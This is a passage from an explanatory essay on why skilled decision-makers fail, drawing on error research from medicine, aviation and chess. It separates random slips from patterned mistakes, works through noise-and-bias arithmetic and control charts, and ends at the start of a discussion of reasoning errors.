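# Surprising failures of skilled decision-makers and how they differ from random error

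## What counts as error, skill and surprise

Skilled decision-makers fail in two ways that can look identical from outside. Random errors vary from one occasion to the next and don't depend on any identifiable feature of the situation. Even the best surgeons and pilots make a few. Surprising failures occur when someone with a good record goes wrong in a situation that seemed just like ones they had handled well before. A remedy for one kind of failure may not help with the other.

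A hypothetical pharmacist has worked for twenty years without a recorded dispensing error. One afternoon she reaches for a box of 5 mg tablets and picks up the 10 mg box beside it. A year later she fills a prescription for a liquid medicine at 100 mg a dose. The liquid has contained 20 mg per millilitre for as long as she has stocked it, so she divides by twenty as usual and writes "5 ml" on the label. But the bottle, which looks the same except for one figure in the small print, now holds liquid at twice the old concentration, so the patient gets 200 mg instead of 100 mg.

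Both times, a good pharmacist handed over twice the right dose. The first time, she knew what to do but did something else. The second time, she did what she meant to, and she would have made the same error with the next patient.

### Error, luck and the quality of a decision

The psychologist James Reason defines an error as a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to achieve its goal, when the failure can't be attributed to chance. In *Error Messages*, a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, Darby (2014) repeats Reason's two examples of the role of chance. A pedestrian hit by falling space debris has failed to cross the street, but she has not made an error. If a golfer slices a ball and it bounces off a tree onto the green, he has achieved his goal, but nobody would call it correct play.

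The clause is harder to apply than the space debris example suggests. Whether chance intervened in the pharmacist's case depends on what she could have known. She had no say in the maker's decision, but the new figure was on the bottle, so a plan that included reading it would have worked, and hers was inadequate. If the factory had accidentally put the new liquid in a bottle showing the old figure, nothing on the shelf could have warned her, and the same overdose would have been bad luck.

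The quality of a decision doesn't always match the quality of its result. In *Behind Human Error*, a survey of accident research, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) complain that people use "error" for problems with either. They distinguish outcome failures, such as a failed mission, from process defects, which are departures from some standard for how to approach a problem, and they describe the link between the two as loose. A physician can assess and treat an accident victim correctly, and the victim may still die because the injuries were too severe. A pilot can misread the cockpit automation's mode, notice an odd indication and recover before any harm occurs.

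Calling a process defective requires a standard, though, and different standards can lead to different judgments. Woods and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which one fuel tank was short of fuel and its gauge was broken. Crews who managed their fuel by the book would lose an engine and a hydraulic system, and all but one did. The flight engineer on the remaining crew was bothered by the broken gauge and had chosen a non-standard fuel configuration as a precaution, so his crew avoided the planned failures. His choice was an error if judged by the rulebook but a success if judged by the result, though he might have mishandled a configuration he seldom used. For such cases, Woods and colleagues use what they call the neutral observer criterion, which is based on what similar practitioners would have thought and done at each point, given the same information and no knowledge of the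 result.

Whether a decision was an error has to be judged without regard to its result, because knowing the result biases the judgment. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated with 692 people an experiment that had originally used 20. Everyone read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition, and an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy but kills 8 per cent of those who have it. About half the participants then learned that the operation had succeeded, and the rest that it had failed. On a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the decision to operate scored 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Everyone already knew the odds, so the result gave them almost no new information about whether the decision was good. Most participants thought the outcome ought to count.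 The gap also appeared among the 44 who said it should not (1.71 against 0.96), though that is a small group judging a single scenario.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

Reason's chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* sorts errors by what the person intended. Slips (errors of action) and lapses (errors of memory) are failures to carry out a plan, while a mistake is a failure of the plan itself.

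James Reason's best-known slip happened in the early 1970s, when he was making tea while his Burmese cat howled to be fed and he spooned the cat food into the teapot. Forgetting to take a letter you meant to post is a lapse. Taking the usual road to the airport on the morning of a marathon is a mistake, because you drive the route as planned but the plan makes you miss your flight.

These distinctions don't rank errors by severity. *Why Do Errors Happen?*, a chapter of the US Institute of Medicine's report *To Err Is Human*, warns against assuming that a slip is minor. A doctor who means to write 1 mg but writes 10 mg can kill a patient, and so can a doctor who chooses the wrong drug after a wrong diagnosis.

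Mistakes are harder to catch. The pharmacist could have found her first error by glancing at the box in her hand. The obvious check for her second, redoing the calculation, would only have reassured her, because she had correctly divided 100 by 20 to get 5.

Real cases are harder to classify than invented ones. In *What causes medication administration errors in a mental health hospital?*, a study based on nurses' own accounts, sixteen of the errors involved slips or lapses and five were mistakes. One experienced nurse, busy at the time, gave a patient co-codamol when his prescription said codeine. He had been on co-codamol since he arrived and had only just changed. The study reasonably classifies this as a slip, since she had seen the word "codeine". But it also looks much like the pharmacist's second error, in which a habit continued after the situation had changed.

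One way to sort such cases is by whether the person already had the correct information. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally took with a single-decker, and six people died. He told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. Reason counts this as a slip, which seems right, because the driver could presumably have said what kind of bus it was if a passenger had asked. The pharmacist, by contrast, could not have given the right concentration if asked.

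### Three levels of performance

The other half of the vocabulary comes from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, whose *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguished three levels at which people control their actions.

Skill-based performance runs smoothly without conscious attention, as in riding a bicycle, and the rider cannot say how she does it. Rule-based performance follows a stored rule or procedure, such as a recipe, and the person can usually report the rule. Knowledge-based performance begins when no known rule fits. The person has to set an explicit goal and test plans, either by trying them out or by checking them mentally against an internal picture of how things work. An everyday example is getting home across a strange city after the trains have stopped.

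Each level has its own kind of error. In *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*, Dörner and Güss (2022) illustrate skill-based error with a cyclist who fails to adjust to a slippery slope, and rule-based error with a chess expert who misreads a position and sacrifices a bishop because the sacrifice has often worked before. On the knowledge-based level, people err because they lack enough knowledge or mental capacity. Reason combined the two schemes by placing slips and lapses on the skill-based level and dividing mistakes between the rule-based and knowledge-based levels.

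"Skill-based" is an awkward label here because it means automatic, not expert. In the ordinary sense, a skilled decision-maker reliably chooses well over some range of situations, and may do so on all three levels. People tend to leave that range unstated, which causes a good deal of trouble.

Rasmussen thought that rules persist by a kind of survival of the fittest, in which people keep the ones that worked before, often without spelling out the goal they serve. A rule therefore reflects how the environment behaved in the past. The pharmacist's "divide by twenty" is an example. The number twenty depends on the product, but after enough years it feels like part of the arithmetic.

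Rule-based mistakes take three forms in Reason's account. People misapply a good rule because they miss the signs against it, as when a family doctor in a flu epidemic sees a feverish child and overlooks meningitis. They apply a bad rule, like the technician who rewired a signal box before the Clapham rail disaster and habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. Or they fail to apply a good rule. The pharmacist, like the family doctor, misapplied a good rule, which had worked for years but stopped working on a particular delivery date. The Josie King Foundation's *Types of Errors*, a teaching page on patient safety, uses "strong but wrong" to describe behaviour that fits past practice better than present circumstances.

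People find it difficult to move up a level and think even when they know that something is wrong. Operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a serious accident in 1979, told Congress that they had been trying to work out which of several procedures to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening. The pharmacist had less reason than they did to stop and think, because she had no alarms, just a routine question with a routine answer.

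### What makes a failure surprising

A failure is surprising when the decision-maker has a good record, the situation resembles ones in which they succeeded, and informed people did not expect the outcome.

The third condition excludes the wrong box, because informed people expect slips of that sort to happen at some rate, even though they can't predict when. Any pharmacist would have said beforehand that one happens sooner or later in anyone's career. Informed people had no such expectation about the liquid medicine.

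A failure is surprising relative to somebody's expectations, so a claim that it was surprising should say whose. If a pharmacist's usual rule fails after a manufacturer changes a label, a pharmacist in the next town who uses the same rule would be astonished, but whoever approved the new label might have been nervous for weeks. The neutral observer criterion offers a reasonable default, which is to use the expectations of people in the same trade with the same information. These people must judge without knowing the result, because people tend to find an outcome more foreseeable once they know it (hindsight bias).

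The first condition is weaker than it looks. Reason points out that most errors have no consequences and that many pass unnoticed even by the people who make them, so a clean record shows only that no errors were detected. A deserved reputation does not give much protection either, since on his account the best people can make the worst errors. They try new techniques at the limits of existing practice, and they often supervise others while doing several things at once.

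### Four explanations of one failure

When someone with a good record fails, at least four explanations compete, and the bare fact of the failure fits all of them.

1. *Bad luck after a sound decision.* The choice was right given what the person could know. Good colleagues would have made it too, and should make it again.
2. *A random slip.* The plan was right and the execution failed. Tomorrow the same person gets it right without anyone having told her anything.
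3. *A wrong mental map.* Her internal picture of the situation contained something false that earlier cases had never exposed. She will repeat the error whenever the same feature comes up, until something corrects her.
4. *A skill that was never there.* The record came from easy cases, from luck, or from colleagues who caught the errors. Trouble should then appear in other places too, as soon as conditions change.

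The second explanation fits the wrong box best. The third fits the liquid medicine best, but the fourth fits almost as well. She had the skill for twenty years if it means dispensing this product correctly while it stays the same. But if it means checking the concentration before working out a dose, she may never have had it, and nobody could tell because the product didn't change for two decades. Her record on that product would be the same either way, so we would have to look at what she did when other products changed.

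The first explanation also has defenders. If nine in ten pharmacists would have read the label as she did, a neutral observer might call her decision reasonable and blame the label. Her belief about the bottle would still be wrong, since a decision can be reasonable even when the belief behind it is false.

### Three contrasts that overlap

Slip versus mistake, noise versus bias, and random versus surprising are three different distinctions, though writers on error often treat them as one. The first concerns whether a single action went wrong in the execution (a slip) or in the plan (a mistake). The second applies to a series of judgments, where noise is their scatter and bias is the average amount by which they miss the truth in one direction. The third concerns how a failure relates to the situation and to what people expected. The pharmacist's two errors happen to fall on opposite sides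 of all three distinctions.

| Contrast | Wrong box | Doubled concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or mistake | Slip: right plan, wrong box | Mistake: a good rule misapplied |
| Noise or bias | Noise, if her rare wrong picks are as often too weak as too strong | Bias: every dose she measures from the new bottles is double |
| Random or surprising | Random: no feature of that afternoon explains it | Surprising: good record, familiar task, a result her peers did not expect |

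Slips can easily become systematic. If the stronger tablets always stand where the pharmacist's hand falls first, her errors are still slips, but they lean towards overdose, and anyone can find the reason by looking at the shelf. Reason gives a real example from British studies of trains passing signals at danger. A large share of these incidents occurred at a small number of signals, and he blames the siting and visibility of those signals more than the drivers. He said there was nothing random about the cat food in the teapot, and he rejects the idea that errors in general are random.

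Mistakes can also be noisy. A doctor who reads the same scan as harmless on Monday and worrying on Thursday has made a mistake on at least one of those days, and his errors need not lean either way. Some failures are neither random nor surprising. A trainee who never learned a dose conversion will get one dose after another wrong, as anyone who knew about the gap in her training would expect.

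## Random error and why it is never zero

Anyone who knows the right answers to a set of judgments can work out how much of the error is bias and how much is noise. Suppose two pharmacy technicians each try to pour 100 ml of the same liquid five times, and a colleague measures each pour.

| Technician | Five attempts (ml) | Average error | Bias² | Noise² | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
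| First | 104, 102, 106, 103, 105 | +4 | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Second | 97, 106, 100, 94, 103 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The mean squared error is the average of the squared misses. The first technician missed by 4, 2, 6, 3 and 5 ml. The squares add up to 90, and dividing by five gives 18. The second technician missed in both directions, and those squares also add up to 90.

Mean squared error equals bias² + noise². Each miss is the average miss, or bias, plus that attempt's deviation from the average. Squaring this sum gives the bias squared, the deviation squared, and twice the product of the two. The deviations add up to zero, so the products cancel when the squared misses are averaged. This leaves bias² plus the average squared deviation, which is noise². *Precision in the Face of Noise* (Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes, 2024) sets out this formula for doctors who plan radiotherapy.

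The two technicians need different help. If the first aims 4 ml lower, her mean squared error falls from 18 to 2. The second would not benefit from changing her aim, because her errors have no consistent direction. If she were estimating a volume instead of pouring it, taking the mean of five independent estimates would on average cut her noise² to a fifth. Averaging would barely help the first technician, whose errors all go in the same direction.

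Squaring the misses is a convention, and it doesn't suit every job. It makes a miss of 4 ml sixteen times as bad as a miss of 1 ml, and it treats an overdose as no worse than an equal underdose, though the overdose might be worse for the patient.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

*Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, applies this arithmetic to organisations where many people make the same kind of judgment. The book calls the total scatter in judgments of the same cases "system noise" and divides it into two parts. Level noise is the variation in people's average judgments, as when one judge is harsher on average than another. Pattern noise is the remaining scatter, which arises because people respond differently to particular cases.

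Wahid and colleagues illustrate both kinds of noise with oncologists who outline tumours on scans. An oncologist who always draws larger outlines than her colleagues adds level noise, and one who differs from his colleagues only on certain types of tumour adds pattern noise. The squares add again: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². If level noise is 3 and pattern noise is 4, system noise is 5, and a department that eliminated level noise would only reduce system noise to 4.

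The third kind, occasion noise, occurs when the same person judges the same case differently at different times, perhaps because they are tired or rushed. Wahid and colleagues count it as part of pattern noise. *How noisy is your company?* (2021), a review of the book in strategy+business, gives the example of fingerprint examiners who changed their opinions when they saw the same prints again weeks later.

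For a single decision-maker, only occasion noise is random error. The oncologist who always draws large outlines has a bias that any colleague who knows her work can predict. The same error can be noise in her department's figures, because patients don't know which doctor they will get.

### The insurance audit

Kahneman traced his interest in noise to an experiment at an insurance company. In an interview that Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes, he explains that the company constructed routine, realistic cases of the kind its specialists saw every day, which involved insuring financial firms against fraud. About 50 underwriters read them and put a dollar value on each. (Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise*, an article on a trade site, gives the number as 48 and the year as 2015.)

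Noise was measured as the difference between two randomly chosen underwriters' premiums for the same case, divided by the average of the two premiums. Kahneman told the podcast Freakonomics that everybody seems to find about 10 per cent tolerable, and that the company's figure was about 50 per cent. The review in strategy+business gives median differences of 55 per cent among the underwriters and 43 per cent among the claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. *Noise* also reports a survey of 828 senior executives in various industries, whose median answer was 10 per cent when asked how much variation they would expect between experts.

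If two premiums average $10,000, a 10 per cent difference means that one underwriter asks for $9,500 and the other for $10,500. At 55 per cent, they ask for $7,250 and $12,750. The customer's price depends on which underwriter gets the file. One senior executive put the yearly cost to the company in the hundreds of millions of dollars, including both business lost to high quotes and losses on low ones.

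The audit measured disagreement because nobody knew the right premium. According to the review *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, many medical judgments can't be checked against a right answer either, because nobody sees how the patient would have done on the other treatment. If all the underwriters had underpriced fraud, the audit would have missed the error. But two different prices for one risk can't both be right, and by the formula above the mean squared error can't be smaller than noise².

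The headline figure of 55 per cent also doesn't show which kind of noise the company had. strategy+business gives the underwriters' differences on a single policy as an example of pattern noise, but two underwriters can differ on one policy because one of them sets higher prices on all policies. Nor does the figure measure how much one underwriter's own price would have changed if she had seen the same file again a month later, which matters most for understanding random error by a skilled individual.

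### A small rate over many steps

The pharmacist's mistake of picking up the wrong box doesn't fit easily into a table of scattered measurements, because she either takes the right box or she doesn't, and nearly always she does. Errors like this are easier to describe with a rate.

Someone who errs once in 200 steps gets any given step right with a probability of 0.995. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting 100 in a row right is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent. The chance falls to 37 per cent for 200 steps and 8 per cent for 500. Someone ten times as reliable, who errs once in 2,000 steps, has a 95 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without error, but only a 37 per cent chance of completing 2,000. The same calculation applies to a chess master's blunders, or to the lapses of a competent reasoner that philosophers call performance errors, as long as the error rate stays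 constant and one error doesn't make another more likely.

Often neither condition holds. Suppose a pharmacist handles 100 prescriptions a day and makes all her errors on one bad day in ten, when she gets one in 20 wrong. Her average error rate is still one in 200, but about 90 per cent of her days are now free of errors instead of 61 per cent, and she makes about five errors on each bad day.

Robert Helmreich and his colleagues had observers record airline crews' errors on ordinary flights, and found that crews made about two per flight leg on average. Dismukes reports this result in *Rethinking Crew Error* and thinks it is probably an undercount, because observers can't see everything. Crews made more errors on challenging flights, so the rate wasn't constant. If errors had come independently at a constant rate of two per leg, about 14 per cent of legs would have had none.

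Almost all of these flights landed safely. Dismukes, a NASA researcher, uses the figure to argue against the idea that a crew whose error led to an accident must have been worse than other crews. He writes that the best expert in the world can carry out a procedure perfectly a hundred times and get it wrong on the next attempt. For example, at an error rate of one in 200, three people in five would get through their first hundred attempts without a fault, and their chance of error on the 101st would still be one in 200.

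### Chance causes and assignable causes

A manager who sees errors rise one week has to decide whether something has changed. Walter Shewhart, a physicist who worked for the Bell telephone system in the 1920s, devised a way to tell. He divided the causes of variation in manufactured parts into two classes. Chance causes are numerous, individually small and always present, and together they produce a scatter with stable limits. An assignable cause is one that an investigator can find and remove, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of metal.

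Shewhart's control chart plots a measurement over time, with a line at its average and limits three standard deviations above and below. The manager leaves the process alone while the points stay within the limits, and looks for an assignable cause when one falls outside them.

A pharmacy that fills 2,000 prescriptions a week and makes an error in one of every 200 averages ten errors a week. The standard deviation is the square root of 2,000 × 0.005 × 0.995, or about 3.2, so limits set three standard deviations from the average are roughly 0.5 and 19.5. A week with 16 errors or a week with four therefore needs no special explanation, and a manager who lectures the staff after the first and rewards them after the second is reacting to chance. A week with 23 errors is above the upper limit, so somebody should find out whether a supplier has changed its packaging or a light has failed above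 the shelves.

Reacting to chance variation can make it worse. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who did much to spread Shewhart's ideas, warned against adjusting a stable process after every result. If the second technician corrects her aim by the size of each miss, aiming 6 ml lower after pouring 6 ml too much, her noise² doubles from 18 to 36, because every pour then contains both its own random error and a correction for the last one.

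The chart can be wrong in both directions. A stable process will put a point outside the limits a few times in a thousand, even though the point has no particular cause. More seriously, a real cause may not push any point outside the limits. When the maker of the liquid medicine doubled its strength, the pharmacist might have made one extra error a week, and an average of eleven errors looks very much like an average of ten. The chart also includes only errors that somebody has noticed, and nobody had noticed hers.

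### Is the remainder unavoidable?

Chance causes are real causes, and Shewhart left them alone because he judged that searching for them was not worth the effort in the existing process. A cause that acts every day, such as a confusing dial, raises the average number of errors, and the control limits rise with it. The chart then shows a stable process, and people may wrongly blame human nature for errors that the dial causes.

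*Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, describes how military investigators in the 1940s blamed a series of crashes on pilot error because other pilots flew the aircraft successfully. The psychologists Paul Fitts and Richard Jones then studied how pilots used their cockpits, and reported in 1947 that pilots misread certain instruments and operated the wrong controls fairly often, especially when they were busy. Fitts and Jones connected these errors to particular features of the displays and the layout of the controls. Most of the errors did no harm, since pilots often caught them in time and a crash usually needed something else to go wrong as well. Improving the dials and controls did more good than telling pilots to be careful.

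In an older case of level noise, the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant, Kinnebrook, in 1796 because their observations didn't match. Friedrich Bessel later compared astronomers with one another and found that their observations differed widely. Observers had to combine the sound of a pendulum clock with the sight of a star crossing a hairline in the telescope, and people did this differently. Dismissing Kinnebrook didn't change this method, and astronomers reduced the differences by changing their instruments and the task.

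Slips also take a few regular forms, which the psychologist Donald Norman classified in 1981. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998), a master's thesis by a US Air Force captain, describes them with examples from flying. In a description error, the person specifies an intention too loosely and acts on a similar object, as when a pilot turns the wrong one of two knobs. In a capture error, a habit takes over. For example, a pilot who used to fly with a flight engineer turns round to give him a job on an aircraft that has none. In the remaining group, errors of activation or triggering, an action that the person has prepared fails to start, starts unintentionally or comes out in reverse.

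The pharmacist's choice of the wrong box looks like a description error, because "the box of that drug on that shelf" fits both the 5 mg and the 10 mg tablets. Moving one of them to another shelf would prevent this error, though a warning to concentrate probably would not. Preventing a capture error instead requires an obstacle at the point where the new task diverges from the old habit.

Interruptions are another preventable cause of error. Among the pilots' errors that Alexander studied, 20 lapses followed an interruption, for instance by a flight attendant, but no slips did. An airline that kept people out of the cockpit at busy moments could expect pilots to forget fewer steps, but it shouldn't expect them to use the wrong knob less often.

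Some errors seem random only because nobody has measured what causes them. Kahneman and Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that judges' sentences can vary with the temperature outside, and that defendants fare worse on hot days. If so, part of what a court would record as occasion noise is predictable from the temperature, and air conditioning might reduce it.

Woods and Cook reject "human error" as an explanation of accidents, but they think researchers can often predict what kind of error people will make. They consider researchers' ability to predict how many errors will occur, and when, very weak. Knowing the kind of error is enough for a designer, who can separate two easily confused boxes without knowing when someone would mix them up. Plenty of errors remain that nobody can predict.

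Paying more attention cannot remove all random error. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* separates two sources of scatter in judgment. People use the available cues inconsistently, and the cues themselves are only loosely connected with the truth. A perfectly consistent underwriter would still misjudge which firms will suffer a fraud because the file doesn't contain the answer, and she would need better information to improve.

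Nearly any particular slip can be prevented, but some slips are almost inevitable over a whole job. A plug that fits only one socket can eliminate one error, but jobs like flying or dispensing have too many steps to make each one error-proof, and safeguards often add steps of their own. New equipment doesn't seem to change the mix of errors much either. Alexander compared reports from highly automated and older aircraft and found no significant difference in the proportions of slips, lapses and mistakes. She couldn't tell whether the automated aircraft had fewer errors overall, because she had no count of uneventful flights.

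### How many errors are slips, and who notices them

Alexander found that airline pilots' errors were less often slips than one might expect of experts, who know what to do. She reviewed 1,091 reports of incidents on commercial passenger flights from a confidential US reporting system, and kept the 245 that described a specific crew error and how someone detected it. In a typical slip, a captain correctly meant to enter 8,000 feet for his descent but entered 3,000. In a typical mistake, another captain waited for the automatic height callouts before raising the nose to land, not realising that the system omits them if the aircraft descends too fast, and landed very hard.

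Of the errors Alexander could classify, 20.1 per cent were slips, 41.4 per cent were lapses and 38.5 per cent were mistakes. Failures to carry out a good plan therefore outnumbered bad plans by about three to two. Her sorting was rather loose, because she placed 185 errors on the skill-based level when only 150 were slips or lapses. At least 35 of the 185 were therefore mistakes, which Reason's scheme does not include at that level.

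Alexander explains the shortage of slips by saying that pilots catch them before anything worth reporting happens. This is plausible, for the same reason that the pharmacist's wrong box was easier to catch than her error with the liquid medicine. A forgotten step is also hard to catch, because it leaves nothing to see. But Alexander infers this explanation from the lack of slips in the reports. Of the slips that were reported, the pilots responsible caught only 14 per cent themselves, against 26 per cent of lapses and 19 per cent of mistakes, and those differences were not statistically significant. Air traffic controllers caught more than half of each type. These figures don't refute her explanation, because a reported slip is one the pilot has already failed to catch early.

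In laboratory studies, researchers can count the errors that people catch at once. Alexander reviews two such studies, each with sixteen people who thought aloud as they worked. Carl Martin Allwood gave his participants statistics problems, and Antonio Rizzo and colleagues asked theirs to search a database under two sets of conditions. The table shows the percentage of errors that nobody noticed. For Allwood's study, errors of execution are counted as slips and errors of method as rule-based mistakes.

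| Task | Slips and lapses | Rule-based mistakes | Knowledge-based mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics problems | 13% | 48% | no comparable figure |
| Database, first condition | 16% | 14% | 18% |
| Database, second condition | 5% | 6% | 32% |

Allwood's results support the usual view that slips are much easier to catch than mistakes. Rizzo's results support it only for knowledge-based mistakes, and only in the second condition. In the first condition, people missed all three kinds of error at about the same rate. Neither study tested experts at work, so we can infer little from the figures about how well a pilot or a pharmacist would catch errors.

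Mistakes seem to make up a larger share of errors when the outcome is worse. Wiegmann and Shappell, whose 1997 study Alexander also reviews, classified the errors in US Navy and Marine Corps aviation accidents and found that mistakes were the most common type, at 57.9 per cent in major accidents and 54.9 per cent in minor ones. In the commercial incidents, which by definition hurt nobody, they were 38.5 per cent. One would expect this difference if people catch slips early but let mistakes continue. However, military flying differs from commercial flying, and the two studies classified errors differently, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

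Estimates of how well people catch their own errors depend heavily on who counts them. When Abigail Sellen asked 75 people to write down every error they made during the day, only 15.6 per cent of the entries were errors that someone else had to point out. But people can't write down errors they never learn about. In a 1962 hospital study, an observer watched nine nurses give out medicines and recorded 93 errors, more than a third of which were missed doses. The nurses had noticed none of the 93 errors. The investigators estimated that the hospital had about 51,000 such errors a year, while its staff had filed 36 reports.

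## How to tell a patterned failure from a random one

A random agent and a patterned agent can both get 5 per cent of their cases wrong. The random agent has a 5 per cent chance of failing on any case. The patterned agent always fails on one type of case, which makes up 5 per cent of the total, and gets every other case right.

Each agent should get about 50 cases wrong in 1,000, and if the cases arrive in random order, one agent is as likely as the other to have a good month or three failures in a row. A manager who records only whether each case succeeded will never tell them apart, no matter how many cases she records. A control chart won't reveal an assignable cause either, because both agents err at a stable rate.

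Repeating a case separates them. Suppose the manager gives the agent a failed case twice more, without saying that it failed. The random agent has a 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025, probability of failing both replays, while the patterned agent is certain to fail both. Two failures are therefore 400 times as likely from the patterned agent as from the random one. A single failed replay would be only 20 times as likely, and one success would rule out the patterned agent.

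The ratio of 400 to 1 measures how much better one explanation predicts the result than the other. The probability that the agent is patterned also depends on how common such agents are. If only one agent in 100 is patterned, the odds start at 99 to 1 against, and two failed replays bring them to 400 to 99 in favour, or about 80 per cent.

A change in the mix of cases also separates the agents. If the bad type rises from 5 to 40 per cent of cases, the random agent still gets 5 per cent wrong, but the patterned agent now gets 40 per cent wrong, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. The table also compares how often a duplicate of the agent would make the same error on the same case, which matters for anyone who relies on second opinions.

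| | Random agent | Patterned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors in 1,000 cases | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of failing two replays of a failed case | 0.25% | 100% |
| Expected errors in 1,000 cases if 40% are the bad type | 50 | 400 |
| Expected errors in 1,000 cases that a duplicate would also make | 2.5 | 50 |

If the pharmacist faced the same situations again, her choice of the wrong box would look like a random error, and her mistake with the liquid medicine would look patterned. A colleague trained at the same counter would probably make only the liquid medicine mistake.

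Most real agents fall in between. An agent that fails half the time on a type that makes up 10 per cent of cases also has an overall error rate of 5 per cent. It fails both of two replays of such a case one time in four, so two failures still favour it over the random agent by 100 to 1. But one successful replay is very weak evidence that the original failure was random, because this agent succeeds half the time even on its bad type.

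Replays are also hard to arrange with people, who remember the case and may learn from the failure. An investigator can disguise the case or give it to the person's colleagues. She can also search the old record for a feature that the failures share, but she is likely to find one whether or not it matters. If she checks 100 irrelevant features against the random agent's errors at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, about five will look connected with failure by chance. She should treat a feature found this way as a guess and test whether it predicts failures in new cases.

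### Blunders in solved chess positions

Chess comes close to supplying the replays, because the same position can turn up in thousands of games. But it is hard to tell which moves were errors, since even the strongest chess programs only estimate how good a position is. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan avoided this problem in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) by studying only positions with six pieces or fewer on the board. Computers have solved all of these by working backwards from finished games, and the resulting "tablebase" lists whether each position is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play.

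In this study, a blunder is a move that worsens the best result the player can still force, for instance by turning a won position into a drawn one. The study excludes lost positions, where no move can make the result worse. It covers 24.6 million decisions from about 200 million amateur games on an internet chess server, and another 880,000 from about a million tournament games between the world's strongest players.

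They measured the danger of a position by the share of its legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 10 of them are blunders, the share, b, is 0.5. Someone who moved at random would blunder half the time in that position. Real players do much better, so the researchers supposed that a player is c times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. The blunders then have a total weight of b and the safe moves a total weight of c(1 − b), so the chance of a blunder is b divided by the sum of the two:

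blunder rate = b / (c − (c − 1)b)

The best-fitting c was about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the masters. With b = 0.5, the amateurs' rate is 0.5/8, or about 6 per cent, and the masters' is 0.5/50.5, or about 1 per cent.

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs (c = 15) | Masters (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

By this formula, a master in a very dangerous position blunders about eleven times as often as an amateur in a safe one. In the games themselves, players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often when b was 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did when b was 0.3. Among the amateurs, an increase of 0.2 in b raised the blunder rate more than a drop of 600 rating points did, even though a player with a 600-point advantage can expect to take about 97 per cent of the points. Time had little effect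 until the last ten seconds or so, when the blunder rate rose sharply.

To compare the predictors directly, Anderson and colleagues took 600,000 amateur decisions, half of them blunders, and had a program guess which were the blunders. Tossing a coin would get 50 per cent right. The program got 55 per cent right using only the players' ratings, 53 per cent using only the time left, and 75 per cent using only measures of the position's difficulty. Adding ratings and time to the difficulty measures made no difference. Using the single number b, the program got 73 per cent right.

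The researchers also gave visitors to two chess forums a version of the task, showing them pairs of positions and asking in which one White had blundered. The 720 participants were right 69 per cent of the time, against 79 per cent for the program, even though they could see the whole board and the players' ratings while the program relied almost entirely on b.

The finding that danger predicts blunders doesn't show that the players misunderstood anything. Danger would predict blunders even for someone who moved at random, because a position with many bad moves offers more chances to go wrong. The finding is still a reason not to treat an error rate as a property of the person alone.

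Skill still matters. A player's rating is a poor predictor of whether they will blunder on a single move, because both strong and weak players usually get it right, but small differences in their blunder rates compound over many moves. At the rates in the table for b = 0.5, a master has an 82 per cent chance of getting through twenty such moves without a blunder, compared with 27 per cent for an amateur.

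### Positions in which stronger players err more

The danger of a position can't explain why some players blunder in it and others don't. Anderson and colleagues took the 25 positions in which the amateurs had blundered more than 500 times and predicted blunders from the player's rating alone. They were right 62 per cent of the time. So skill still matters when the position is fixed, and stronger players usually blunder less.

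In some common positions, though, stronger and weaker players blundered at about the same rate, and in several the stronger players blundered more. The researchers call these positions "skill-anomalous" and find them surprising. They considered whether the stronger players might be deliberately giving something up for the sake of the whole game, but ruled this out because the player to move in each example had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so giving up the win gained nothing.

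They don't offer a cause. One possibility is that stronger players have learned a rule that works in most similar endings but fails in these, while weaker players don't know the rule and have to work out the move. This would resemble the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution blocks a better one. But the stronger players might also have had less time on the clock when they reached these positions, or have moved faster because the win looked easy. Testing the first explanation would require knowing which wrong moves the stronger players chose, since most of them should have made the same one if they were following such a rule.

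These positions are the study's best candidates for the patterned agent's kind of failure, because more skill doesn't reduce errors in them, though it reduces nearly every kind of random error. They are still only candidates, because a player who errs once in one of them won't necessarily err the next time.

The amateurs also had only three minutes each for the whole game, so a player might know the right move but click on the wrong square. The database records that slip as the same error as a misjudged ending. Haste can't explain everything, because difficulty predicted the masters' blunders slightly better than the amateurs', at 77 per cent, and the masters were playing tournament games. The results cover only the last stage of a game, when few pieces remain, and the definition of a blunder excludes moves that keep a draw but make it much harder to hold.

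### Are errors of reasoning only lapses?

Philosophers and psychologists have argued over the same distinction in ordinary reasoning. By the 1970s, experimenters had reported that people make serious errors in logic and probability, and some drew bleak conclusions about human rationality. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?*, Cohen (2008; first published in 1981) finds this paradoxical, because the students who fail in these experiments come from the population that staffs the institutions of modern civilisation.

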